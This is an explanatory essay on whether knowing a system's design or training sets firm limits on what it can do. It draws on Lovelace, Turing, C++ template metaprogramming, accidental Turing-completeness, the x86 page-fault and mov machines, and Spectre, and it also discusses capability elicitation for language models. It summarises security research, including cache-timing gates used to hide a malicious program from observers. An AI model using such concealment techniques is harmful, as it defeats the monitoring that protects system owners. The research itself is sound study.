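# Does designing a system's training process tell us what the system can do?

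## The claim under test and the terms it needs

People who build a machine usually know what it can do because they built it to do that, but in computing this is not always true. Security researchers have found that some ordinary software can be made to work as a computer, which its developers never planned. Companies that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, test each finished model to find out what it can do. This matters most for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into other people's computers, because a decision to release a model may depend on a claim that it cannot do some particular thing.

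A capability is anything that users could get a system to do with some input and set-up available to them, even if no one has found it yet. A capability bound is a justified statement that a system cannot do something under stated conditions of use. The claim under test is that knowing how a system was designed or trained lets us establish such bounds.

Engineering gives good reason to believe the claim. Before anyone builds a bridge, an engineer sizes its structural elements for the traffic it will carry, as the Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* describes. The finished bridge has two published limits, which *Definition of Load Ratings*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), gives as the load that can safely use the bridge indefinitely and the higher load that is the most it may ever carry. Chip makers likewise state the voltages and clock speeds their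 products tolerate. Such limits usually hold, and products also lack functions they weren't designed for, as a pocket calculator lacks the ability to play chess. A function needs parts to perform it, and designers include the parts they need and leave out the rest, so anyone who knows the design knows which functions the system lacks.

Even for bridges, the design is only part of the evidence. The Federal Highway Administration (2015) defines load rating as a calculation from the as-built plans, supplemented by the latest field inspection, and inspectors return every two years. The rating also covers only the weight a bridge can carry, not every use people might find for it.

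### Lovelace and Turing

The best-known version of the claim about computers dates from 1843, before any computer had been built. That year Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and added a sentence that people still quote: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

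Her other notes weaken this claim, which on its own looks like a limit that follows from the design. She compares the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which had seven columns of discs and could only add each column to the next. We can tell from that design that the machine could tabulate polynomials up to the sixth degree exactly, approximate some other series, and do nothing else. Users of the Analytical Engine would write its instructions on punched cards, and she saw "no finite line of demarcation" limiting its powers. She thought they extended as far as its users' knowledge of mathematics, so the limit would move as users learned more. She suggested that the engine might even compose music, if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. But she thought only building the engine and trying it would show to everyone's satisfaction whether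 it could follow mathematical analysis in its whole extent.

Turing's (1950) first reply to her remark, in his paper on whether machines can think, was that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that learns. If any digital machine can "originate" something, the Analytical Engine could too. Turing supposed that this had not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, so on his account Babbage underestimated the first general-purpose computer, which he had designed himself. Turing added that they were under no obligation to claim everything they could have claimed.

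Turing's famous second reply is that machines "take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that the surprises often came from his own slipshod calculations, which weakens them as evidence. A calculator can also surprise its owner with the product of two long numbers while doing only arithmetic. His explanation of why people think machines cannot surprise us is stronger. Philosophers and mathematicians, he wrote, tend to assume that a mind which has a fact has all the fact's consequences at the same moment. But a designer can know every rule in a machine without having worked out what the rules jointly allow. As a demonstration, Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

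### A strong and a modest reading

People can easily confuse two claims about what a system's design or training tells us. The strong claim is that knowing these gives us a reliable upper limit on what the system can do, while the modest claim is that it gives us useful expectations that can be wrong.

The strong and modest readings need different evidence. A few well-documented failures are enough to refute the strong reading as a general rule, particularly if they come from unrelated technologies and the designers were competent. The same failures are little evidence against the modest reading, which allows for them. Evidence against that reading would have to show that designers' expectations are little better than guesses. A collection of surprising cases cannot show this, since nobody collects the cases in which a system did what its makers expected. Even the strong reading is true of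 some machines, such as the Difference Engine. The explanation of why it fails for others starts with how little a machine needs in order to compute anything computable.

### From one logic gate to any computation

A logic gate takes signals that are either 0 or 1 and produces another. The NAND gate (short for "not and") has two inputs and produces 0 only when both are 1:

| a | b | NAND(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
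| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A NAND gate that receives the same signal at both inputs reverses it, so NOT(a) = NAND(a, a). Reversing the output of a NAND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND (AND(a, b) = NOT(NAND(a, b))). Reversing both inputs before they reach the gate gives 1 when at least one of the original inputs is 1, which is OR (OR(a, b) = NAND(NOT(a), NOT(b))). An engineer can combine NOT, AND and OR into a circuit for any fixed table of inputs and outputs, including the addition of two numbers of a given length, and can therefore build all of these circuits from NAND gates alone.

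Such a circuit still has a fixed number of inputs. The textbook chapter *Loops and infinity* gives the example of checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A child could apply the same method to a string of any length, but a circuit that checks five bits can't check six because it has no memory and can't repeat steps.

The same gates can also provide memory. In lecture notes on computer science, Angluin wires two NAND gates in a loop, so that each takes the other's output as one of its inputs. While both outside inputs are 1, the pair can stay in either of two states, with the first gate outputting 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Briefly setting one outside input to 0 puts the pair into one of these states, and it stays there after the input returns to 1, so the pair stores one bit.

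Repetition means repeatedly applying the same rules to whatever the memory currently holds. The Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, has little more than this. It consists of a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table gives either a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, or an instruction to stop. With the right table, the machine can compute anything a program in C, Java or Python can. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory.

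A pocket calculator also contains many gates, but it remains a calculator because its user cannot rearrange them. Turing-completeness requires that someone can choose, through the inputs, which operation happens next and on which stored values. Once someone can, the argument from missing parts fails, because the parts installed for one function also suffice for every other. Only a sequence of instructions was missing, and a user can supply it.

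Every real machine has finite memory, so, as cp4space's *Linear-bounded automata* points out, an ordinary computer strictly belongs to a weaker class than Turing machines, which have an endless tape. The design therefore sets a firm upper limit on what the machine can do. For example, a device with 1,000 bits of memory cannot hold a film. But 1,000 bits can take 2^1000 different patterns, a number with about 300 digits, so nobody can check them all to see what the device might do. Knowing that memory is finite rules out some very large computations but doesn't answer most of the interesting questions about what a machine can do.

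### Weird machines, and the difference access makes

A program limits which of a computer's abilities a user can reach, but the computer keeps them all. The security researcher Thomas Dullien explains in a lecture that a programmer wants a machine for one specific job but has only a general-purpose computer, so the programmer builds an emulator of that machine on it. Dullien calls this the essence of programming.

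Sometimes the restriction fails, and an unexpected input or an overly flexible feature puts the program into a state its author never considered. The program's own code keeps running on that state, and further inputs steer it. A weird machine is an unintended computer of this kind inside a system, and someone programs it by choosing the system's inputs. The phrase dates from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, and Dullien later defined it formally. The attacker doesn't need to supply code in the usual sense, because data can make existing pieces of code run in a new order. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) treats a working attack of this sort as a constructive proof, meaning that it shows by example that the target could perform a computation its owners had thought impossible.

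They also describe a bound that stopped holding. In the days of plain-text email, a hoax called Good Times warned that merely reading a certain message would wreck the reader's computer. Experts rightly laughed at it, since plain text could not take over a mail program. A few years later, mail programs began to accept messages with active content, and advice not to open suspicious emails became sensible. The experts' bound was sound while email was plain text, but most people didn't notice when that condition changed.

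Accidental Turing-completeness is common even in systems that nobody has broken. The online catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* includes the card game Magic: The Gathering and PowerPoint's animation features, provided that, in PowerPoint, someone keeps clicking the only available trigger. Because the catalogue lists only surprises, it can't show how often designers are right. It leaves out most configuration languages and text-editing tools because experienced people expect them to be Turing-complete, and it includes a list of warning signs, such as search-and-replace rules or cells that change according to their neighbours. This fits the modest reading of the claim, since knowing a system's design gives a fair idea of where hidden computing power may lie, but that knowledge is much less help in establishing that there is none.

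Computing power alone also does not let a system affect anything outside itself. A slide show that simulates a computer could in principle search for prime numbers, but it could not delete a file unless PowerPoint gave it a way to. WASI, an interface between WebAssembly programs and the computer that runs them, enforces this separation. According to its *Security* page, a program starts with no access to files or networks and can perform only the operations that the host grants. Conversely, a trivial program with permission to erase a disk can do great damage. Bratus and Bangert (2013) warn in *Page Fault Liberation Army* that Turing-completeness only describes kinds of computation, and they wish for a finer scale better suited to measuring an attacker's power. Computing power and access do interact, since an attacker who can run a program inside the target can calculate the next move instead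 of guessing blindly. A useful capability bound therefore has to cover both what a system can compute and what it can access.

### How people train a language model

Every system discussed so far has rules that someone wrote. A language model instead has weights, often many billions of numbers, which nobody sets by hand. Developers choose the training process, which consists of the data, the objective, the architecture (the fixed pattern of calculations that uses the weights) and the optimisation steps that adjust the weights. The process usually runs in three stages.

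The first is text prediction. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software compares this with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, for each token is

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/8, its loss is 3 bits, and if it gave the token 1/2, its loss is 1 bit. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

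The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers typically begin with examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions, and use the same kind of prediction loss. The third stage, reinforcement learning, is also a form of fine-tuning. The model produces its own attempts, and a person, another model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, scores them. The optimiser then makes high-scoring attempts more probable. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German news site heise, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recent improvements as coming increasingly from these later stages.

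Developers specify a score to improve and never write down a list of functions. Suppose the training text contains "37 × 48 = 1776". A model can lower its loss on that line equally well by storing the answer or by having weights that carry out multiplication. The difference appears only on multiplication problems that were not in the text. Similarly, a reward for code that passes its tests favours whatever produces passing code, including general skills that are useful for other purposes.

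Turing described the situation fairly exactly in 1950, when he proposed educating a simple "child" machine. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. The teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. That partial ability to predict is close to the modest reading. Developers do know a good deal. For example, a model trained on no Finnish will probably write poor Finnish, and one rewarded for passing software tests will probably get better at software. But developers set the weights only indirectly, by choosing a target and a method of search.

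Finding out what the weights can do takes separate work called elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities with prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The results depend heavily on effort. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, a single try will most likely fail and suggest that the model cannot solve it. With a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, although the user still needs a way to recognise the correct answer. Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret, because further training can teach a new skill as well as bring out an existing one. For setting an upper limit on what users can do with a model, this distinction matters less than whether they can fine-tune it themselves, which anyone who can download the weights and has the hardware can do.

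## C++ templates: a programming language nobody planned

C++ is a general-purpose programming language from the early 1980s. A compiler translates C++ code into instructions for a processor, and the resulting program normally does its calculations later, when someone runs it. The language's designer added templates so that people could reuse code, but templates also turned out to let programmers use the compiler itself for general-purpose computation.

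Every value in C++ has a type, such as whole number or complex number, and code for one type doesn't automatically work for another. A programmer who needed lists of both whole numbers and complex numbers might have to write nearly the same code twice. In *Parameterized Types for C++* (1988), the language's designer, Bjarne Stroustrup, proposed that the programmer write the list once, as a template with a blank for the type. When a program mentions `vector<int>`, the compiler puts `int` (whole number) in the blank and produces that version of the list, a step called instantiation. The standards committee accepted templates in 1990, and a compiler that supported them came out the next year, according to the Computer History Museum's *C++ History Collection*.

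The proposal went a little beyond filling in types. The blank could also take a number, for example to fix the size of a buffer. Programmers could write a special version of an operation for one particular type, perhaps a faster one, and the compiler would use it instead of the general version. Producing one version could also require the compiler to produce others. Stroustrup saw this recursion but expected its depth to be typically 1, and he wanted a safeguard against runaway recursion. His example was a function that calls itself with a pointer to its own type of argument, so the compiler needs a version for pointers, then one for pointers to pointers, and so on forever. He also saw no need for code whose control flow depends on the properties of a type.

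### Prime numbers in the error messages

In 1994 Erwin Unruh of Siemens showed the committee a program that did not compile, as Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming* recounts. The compiler's error messages listed the prime numbers from 2 up to a limit the programmer could set, according to Vandevoorde and Josuttis (2002), in *Metaprograms*. The templates tested each number for divisors and, for each prime, made the compiler attempt a forbidden conversion to a type with that number in its name, such as `D<2>`, `D<3>` or `D<5>`. The primes were found during compilation, and the error messages were the only output.

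A factorial shows the mechanism more simply. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and it is a standard teaching example, as in Stanford's *Handout 12 Metaprogramming*. Two templates are enough:

```
template <int N> struct Fact    { static const int value = N * Fact<N - 1>::value; };
template <>      struct Fact<0> { static const int value = 1; };
```

The first line is a general rule, that the factorial of N is N times the factorial of N − 1. The second is a special version for 0. Suppose a program mentions `Fact<4>::value`. The compiler finds no special version for 4, so it applies the general rule and discovers that it needs `Fact<3>` before it can finish. For the same reason it then needs `Fact<2>`, `Fact<1>` and `Fact<0>`. At 0 the special version matches and supplies the value 1. The compiler can now work back up:

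| Version | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `Fact<0>` | special version | 1 |
| `Fact<1>` | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| `Fact<2>` | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| `Fact<3>` | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| `Fact<4>` | 4 × 6 | 24 |

The compiler can then put the constant 24 in the finished program, which does none of these multiplications when it runs.

Recursion acts as a loop here, because the compiler applies the same rule repeatedly. Pattern matching acts as an "if" by choosing between the general version and the special version for 0. Without the special version, the compiler would carry on to −1 and −2 and never reach an answer. The values the compiler calculates along the way serve as memory. A programming language needs little beyond these three elements, and each has an ordinary use in a system for reusing code.

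Arch Robison pointed out in 2001 that the committee had asked for recursive templates, which the compiler would choose by pattern matching and instantiate only on demand. *Unexpectedly Turing-complete*, an online list by thaliaarchi, quotes his remark that functional programmers, who write programs as sets of definitions like the two above, would find it obvious that this made a programming language. The design documents were therefore enough to predict the result, at least for a reader with the right background, which favours the modest reading. The committee members who had written and approved those documents realised it only later.

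Stroustrup has since answered the charge that he didn't understand what he was doing. He grants that he did not foresee every technique, but says he deliberately aimed for generality because he did not want his own imagination to limit what the language could do. He recalls opposing any restriction when Unruh presented the program, and saying something like "Wow, that's neat!" He was defending his reputation when he wrote this, but the 1988 paper mostly supports his account. It argues against limiting what can fill a template's blank unless there is a compelling reason, though it contains no sign that he had whole programs in mind.

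### Veldhuizen's proof

Todd Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* builds a Turing machine out of templates, which shows that they can compute anything computable. Template programs for factorials and primes don't show this, just as the Difference Engine's tables didn't show that it could compute everything.

The construction needs no arithmetic. Each state of the machine and each symbol on its tape becomes an empty type, which matters only for its name. The tape becomes a chain of pairs, so that the three cells a, blank, a are

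`Pair<A, Pair<Blank, Pair<A, Nil> > >`

where `Nil` marks the end. To record the position of the head, Veldhuizen splits the tape into the cells to its left, the cell under it and the cells to its right. He stores the left part in reverse order, so that the cell beside the head always comes first in its chain.

Each line of the machine's rule table then becomes a special version of one template. For example, one version covers state Q0 with symbol A and gives the new state Q1 and an instruction to write a blank. Another template, `Configuration`, takes the current state and the three parts of the tape. It looks up the matching rule, works out the next configuration, and makes the compiler instantiate it. The compiler therefore creates a new type for every step the machine takes. If the head moves right beyond the last symbol, another special version adds a blank cell, so the tape never runs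 out.

Veldhuizen ran the construction on a small machine that replaces a row of a's with blanks. He left the halting version without a result, so the compiler stopped there with an error. The error messages, read from the bottom up, showed each configuration from the starting tape to the final one. The same construction works for any rule table, including that of a universal machine, so templates are Turing-complete if the compiler puts no limit on instantiations. He calls this a proof sketch because a rigorous proof would need a formal definition of how template instantiation works, and nobody had written one. A mistake seems unlikely, since the construction runs.

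To compile such a program, the compiler has to run the machine, and it finishes only if the machine halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. So no compiler can decide for every program whether compilation will end, though many cases, such as the factorial above, are easy. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost any question about what a program computes.

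Compilers deal with this by stopping when instantiations nest too deeply. The committee allowed them to set a limit and recommended that it be at least 17 levels. In an interview, Redgate's *The Marmite or Miracle Whip of Computer Languages*, Stroustrup recalls critics who warned that a compiler might never finish, and replies that they seem to have forgotten such limits. He is right that a depth limit eventually ends every compilation, but Veldhuizen also wrote a program of a few lines that stays within 17 levels and in which each version of a template needs five more at the next level. He gives the total as 5^17, about 763 billion instantiations, although adding up the levels gives nearer 191 billion. Replacing the five with a larger number can make the total arbitrarily large. C++ Truths' *C++ templates are turing complete* (2005) reports that the program takes more than 24 hours to compile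 on a dedicated machine with two processors.

By 2009 so many programmers relied on computing with templates that 17 levels had become too few. The committee raised the recommended limit to 1,024, as WG21's *Limit on recursively nested template instantiations* (2009) records, even though the comment that prompted the change expressed doubt that depth was useful to measure. According to its manual, GCC, a widely used compiler, defaults to 900 levels because it can run out of stack space, the memory it uses to keep track of nested work, before reaching 1,024. These limits were compromises between users' demands and their computers' memory, so they are a poor guide to which programs templates can run.

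### Cards, slides and style sheets

Gwern Branwen's catalogue, *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, also covers systems that, unlike templates, have no obvious connection with programming, and even the circuitry x86 processors use to handle memory faults. The trading card game Magic: The Gathering is a good example because its designers were writing rules for people. In 2019, Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed how to set up a game that carries out the steps of a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols. Churchill's earlier designs required players to make particular choices, but this one does not. According to thaliaarchi's summary, the first player is guaranteed to win if and only if the machine halts. So even someone who knows the rules perfectly cannot have a method for working out, for every such position, whether the first player will win.

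Tom Wildenhain built a Turing machine from PowerPoint animations and presented it in 2017 at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. It reads its program from punched cards drawn on the slide and can run any code, though very slowly, according to Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017). It uses about 1,600 animations and 700 shapes, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI, Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024). Microsoft's developers let animations trigger one another, presumably so that people could make livelier slides.

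CSS is the language that sets the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. People had already shown that it could compute if someone kept clicking the mouse to advance the calculation. In February 2026, Lyra Rebane's *x86CSS* removed the need for clicks. Her style sheet imitates the 8086, the 16-bit ancestor of the processors in most PCs, and runs C programs that an ordinary compiler has translated into 8086 machine code. A CSS animation acts as the clock. The page includes a script that makes the clock faster and steadier, but the processor works without it, so the page can still run programs when a user has disabled JavaScript.

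Rebane's processor works only in Chromium-based browsers because it depends on recent additions to CSS, such as an `if()` function. A claim that CSS cannot compute without a user's help may well have been true a few years earlier. Whether that claim was true depended on the version of the software, as did the experts' confidence that reading an email was safe.

Some systems on these lists have effective limits. JPEG XL, an image format, can run Rule 110, a simple pattern-growing rule that is Turing-complete on an endless grid. But the format appears to divide pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, which *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes as a severe limit on what such a rule can compute. The squares are apparently there to let several processors decode one picture at once, so this limit is as accidental as the computing power it restricts. According to beza1e1, an older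 list, the C preprocessor, a text-replacement tool, is Turing-complete only if something outside it keeps feeding its output back in. Anyone checking a design for hidden computers also has to look for accidental limits on what they can compute.

### Computing without access

A natural response is that none of this matters for safety because a template program, even if it can compute anything, cannot open a file or network connection, so the worst it can produce is a strange error message.

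The strong reading can hold for access to the outside world, provided the list of operations that reach it is complete. Templates include no operation for reading a file or contacting another computer, and no arrangement of types and constants will create one. The Magic machine can only decide the outcome of a card game, and Rebane's processor can only write to its part of the screen and read an on-screen keyboard. These bounds follow from the design and are much easier to establish than bounds on computation, because a system usually has few operations that reach the outside world but endless possible programs.

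The objection wrongly assumes that a template program without direct access to files and networks has no effects. A 24-hour compilation ties up a machine, which matters to anyone who runs a service that compiles strangers' code, and no test can identify every program that would take this long to compile. Vandevoorde and Josuttis also describe template programs that generate other code, for example by writing out a loop's steps one by one to make it faster. That code later runs as part of an ordinary program, with that program's access to files and networks.

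The list of operations can also change or be incomplete. SVG, an image format, is Turing-complete, and a failed draft of version 1.2 would have let images open network connections, according to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*. Branwen also gives the example of JavaScript that stays confined to a web page but extracts passwords through Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip disturbs the data stored nearby. A list of what the browser permits would not include this, because the attack works through the hardware. An attacker who has computing power in one place can also look for access in another. The attackers who built a computer out of an image decoder's compression operations relied on a separate memory error to reach the rest of the phone.

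## The x86 processor: computing through page faults and speculative execution

Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, the family that began with Intel's 8086. Intel's manuals describe every instruction (a basic operation such as adding two numbers) and its effect on memory and on the registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. This official description is the instruction set architecture. People who write operating systems, compilers and security proofs rely on it, so few designs have had as many expert readers. Researchers have still found ways to compute on x86 chips that these readers had missed, using the circuitry that handles memory errors and the traces left by work the processor has discarded.

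### Memory faults as a one-instruction computer

A computer runs many programs at once, and each uses memory addresses as if it had the machine to itself. The processor translates these addresses into real locations using page tables, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps in memory. If a program uses an address that has no valid entry or that it isn't allowed to use, the processor raises a page fault, which means it abandons the instruction and starts a kernel routine called a handler. The handler may fetch missing data from disk and let the program continue, or it may stop a program that tried to read another program's memory.

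In 2013, Bangert, Bratus and colleagues showed in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* that the x86 page fault mechanism can compute on its own. They gave the page fault handler an invalid address. When a fault occurs, the processor tries to fetch the handler's first instruction, which causes another fault, and so on. No instruction ever completes, but the processor does some bookkeeping each time.

Computing through page faults relies on an old x86 feature that responds to a fault by switching tasks, saving the registers to memory and loading another set. Kernel developers could use it to recover from errors that had corrupted the processor's state. The stack pointer, one of the registers, holds the address below which the processor will next write temporary data. After loading the new registers, the processor writes an error code there and lowers the stack pointer by 4. The next task switch saves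 the lowered value. The blog post *instruction less computation* (2015) explains that if a number n is stored as the address 4n, the processor has taken a number from memory, subtracted 1 and put the result back. If the number was already 0, the processor has no valid place to write the error code, so it raises a double fault, a different error with its own handler entry.

This gives a computer with a single instruction. It takes the number in one memory cell and, if the number is above 0, subtracts 1, stores the result in a chosen cell and goes to instruction A. If the number is 0, it stores 0 and goes to instruction B. Two such instructions can subtract y from x. The first lowers y and passes to the second, or stops if y is 0, and the second lowers x and returns to the first:

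| Step | What happens | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | lower y | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | lower x | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | lower y | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | lower x | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | y is 0, so stop | 3 | 0 |

Earlier work had proved that subtraction combined with a branch is enough for Turing-completeness, and Bangert and colleagues built that operation from their own. They also wrote a compiler that turns programs into the necessary tables. Their demonstration plays the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Page faults alone calculate each generation, using 31 instructions per grid cell, and then the processor returns to ordinary code to draw the picture. The compiler could handle only a few thousand instructions, and each memory cell could hold numbers only up to 1,023.

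Every table entry was well formed and used only documented features. The designers had included a safeguard against endless loops of task switches. The processor marks a task as busy when entering it and will not enter a busy task again. But the mark is a single bit in the same memory that task switches write to, and the researchers arranged the tables so that saving the registers would also clear it.

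The researchers found many bugs in emulators, which are programs that imitate a processor. None of the emulators they tried reproduced all the behaviour their machine needed, so even people whose job was to reimplement the processor's design had missed this part of it. The researchers suspected that emulator developers test mainly against popular operating systems and seldom against the hardware specification.

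Only the kernel can set up these tables, so anyone able to run the fault machine already controls the computer. Bangert and colleagues say the machine is neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. But it undermines a common way of checking what a computer has done, which is to examine the instructions it completed, because the fault machine would complete none.

Dolan's *mov is Turing-complete*, published the same year, uses almost no instructions except the x86 instruction `mov`, which copies a value from one place to another and can't compare two values or choose between them. To compare two addresses, Dolan writes 0 at the first and 1 at the second, then reads the first. The result is 1 if the addresses are the same, because the second write replaced the first, and 0 if they differ. The program can then choose between two values by using the result as a position in a list. Dolan builds a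 Turing machine this way, adding one jump at the end to send the program back to its start. To halt, the program reads an invalid address.

A security rule that banned every arithmetic and comparison instruction would therefore not limit what a program can calculate. Dolan's proof and the fault machine follow from published rules, as the computing power of C++ templates did, so a patient reader could have worked both out on paper.

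### Why processors guess

The instruction set architecture describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. A processor could do hundreds of simple operations while it waits for one piece of data from main memory, so processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and much faster memory.

Programs constantly reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a condition, and the data needed to evaluate that condition may not have arrived yet. A branch predictor in the x86 processor predicts the outcome from past outcomes, and the processor continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. This saves time when the prediction is correct. When it is wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the branch, so that the registers and memory look as if it had never taken the wrong path.

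*SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, explains that when the processor executes the wrong path, it erases the effects a programmer can see, but data loaded on that path can stay in the cache. Another program can detect the leftover data by measuring how long a memory access takes.

In January 2018, *Spectre Attacks* showed that these traces can reveal secrets. Suppose a program lets its users read a list of ten items and checks every request. If the processor wrongly predicts that a request will pass the check, it may read whatever lies beyond the list, perhaps part of a password, and use it in further work before detecting the mistake. It then discards the results, but the cache keeps a trace that depends on the secret. Vulnerable processors from Intel, AMD and Arm were in billions of devices. The attack broke assumptions that operating systems relied on to keep programs separate,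 and even assumptions behind existing defences against cache timing.

Mainstream processors had been executing instructions speculatively since the 1990s, and researchers already knew that cache timing could leak secrets. But Trujillo and Yan recall in *TONTOU* that people at first saw a wrong prediction mainly as a performance issue. The processors passed the usual test of correctness, which is whether the chip ends up with the right results. The attacked program could also be correct, since it checked every request. The discovery came from combining branch prediction, which engineers studied for speed, with cache timing, which security researchers studied for leaks.

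Spectre is an important exception to the rule that limits on what a system can access are easier to establish than limits on what it can compute. An analyst could have confirmed that a check protects every instruction that reads memory and still have missed the reads that the processor made and then cancelled.

### Logic gates made from timing

Spectre leaks data through the traces of discarded work, and *Computing with Time* (Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues, 2021) uses such traces to calculate. A chosen piece of data represents a 1 if it is in the cache and a 0 if it isn't. A program writes a 1 by accessing the data and a 0 by removing it from the cache, and reads the bit by timing an access. In the paper's tests of one gate, a typical access took 36 processor cycles for a 1 and 222 for a 0. Reading the bit also loads the data into the cache, so the bit is always 1 afterward.

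Their gates depend on timing. The processor briefly does work that it will later discard, and during that time it needs two pieces of data, the inputs, before it can load a third, the output. If both inputs are in the cache, it loads the output into the cache in time. If either has to come from main memory, time runs out and the output stays out of the cache. If cached data counts as 1 and uncached data as 0, this makes an AND gate, although no instruction performs an AND. An arrangement in which either input is enough gives OR. They also built NAND, which is sufficient to build any other logic gate.

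They made some gates from wrong branch predictions and others from an Intel feature called TSX, which cancels a block of instructions if something goes wrong partway through. The accuracy varied:

| Gate | Source of the discarded work | Correct results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | wrong prediction | 319,994 of 320,000 | 99.998% |
| OR | wrong prediction | 319,988 of 320,000 | 99.996% |
| AND | TSX | 62,880 of 64,000 | 98.3% |
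| OR | TSX | 61,922 of 64,000 | 96.8% |
| XOR | TSX | 59,259 of 64,000 | 92.6% |

As a harder test, the researchers computed SHA-1, a function that turns any data into a 160-bit fingerprint. The calculation needs more than 100,000 gate operations, and an error in a single bit almost always ruins the answer. Even with the best AND gate in the table, the chance of completing 100,000 operations without an error is 0.99998125^100,000, or about 15%. The researchers therefore repeated every operation, took the median of ten timings, and took a vote among several of these medians. In one typical run, two of about 3.1 million medians were wrong, and the votes corrected both.

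All ten runs gave the right fingerprint, but each took about 26 minutes, while an ordinary program finishes the same job in roughly a microsecond. Ordinary code decided which gate to run next, and about 42% of the intermediate results passed through normal memory. The processor could already compute anything, so the gates added no computing power, but they could conceal a computation. The researchers used them to hide a malicious program so that someone watching every register and memory location would not see what it did until a secret signal arrived.

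Within three years, later designs had greatly reduced the slowness and errors of the 2021 results, so those results did not show the technique's limits. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2024), in *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality*, report that a later design by another group computed the same fingerprint in 923 milliseconds, about 1,700 times faster. Their own design was about 25 times faster again. It stores each bit in two cache entries, exactly one of which should be loaded, so finding both or neither loaded reveals an error. In one circuit, this raised the accuracy from 0.3% to 99.9%. They also wrote a compiler that turns C or C++ code into such circuits, which experts had previously built by hand.

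### In what sense the designers did not know

Evtyushkin and colleagues describe the page-fault machine as "unexpected (but specified)". The processor's designers had published all the rules it relies on but had not foreseen this consequence. Less was published about the mechanisms behind the timing gates. Every textbook on processors describes caches and branch prediction, but the 2024 version of *Computing with Time* notes that little information is available about how they work inside a particular chip. The manuals' model of instructions also leaves out timing, so nobody could have derived Spectre from that model alone. The chips' engineers had the missing details because they had designed the caches and predictors, but most of them still did not see what a program could do with the two together.

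Leaving timing out was reasonable because it lets the same program run on chips built decades apart, and lets engineers make new chips faster without breaking old software. But a guarantee based on the model covers only what the model describes, and even a mathematical proof can fail when the hardware does something else. Wang and colleagues call the real processor a "strict superset" of the one in the manual, because it does everything the manual describes and also has other behaviour that programs can influence and observe.

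*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the 2024 version, draws a much broader conclusion, that apparently no modern computing system is only and exactly what its builders meant it to be. Its best evidence is that Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown, at first looked like oddities of x86 but grew into more than 50 families of unintended behaviour, which affect all modern high-performance processors. This is strong evidence about processors that use speculative execution, but weaker evidence about computing systems in general, because published surprises are a selected sample here too.

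The later discoveries also show that knowing a design is useful. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers in Germany and Belgium demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on commercial processors that use RISC-V, a newer instruction set open to any company. On one chip they read the Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes per second. Some people had assumed that RISC-V's simpler design made its chips immune. The result fits the modest reading, because an engineer who knew about Spectre, and knew that these processors execute instructions speculatively, had good reason to expect it.

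### Repairs since 2018

Processor makers could have removed the problem by ending speculation, but their chips would have become much slower. They and the developers of operating systems instead tried to stop attackers from influencing the predictions that matter. One early measure was to add instructions that make the processor wait at sensitive branches. Others rewrote parts of the kernel or separated its predictions from those of ordinary programs. Trujillo and Yan trace how several of these defences rested on an assumption that later research overturned:

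| Defence | Assumption | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Replace vulnerable jumps with "return" instructions | Attackers can't influence predictions for returns | Retbleed showed that they can |
| Separate the kernel's predictions from other programs' | Other programs can't steer the kernel's predictions | Branch History Injection steered them through the record of recent branches |
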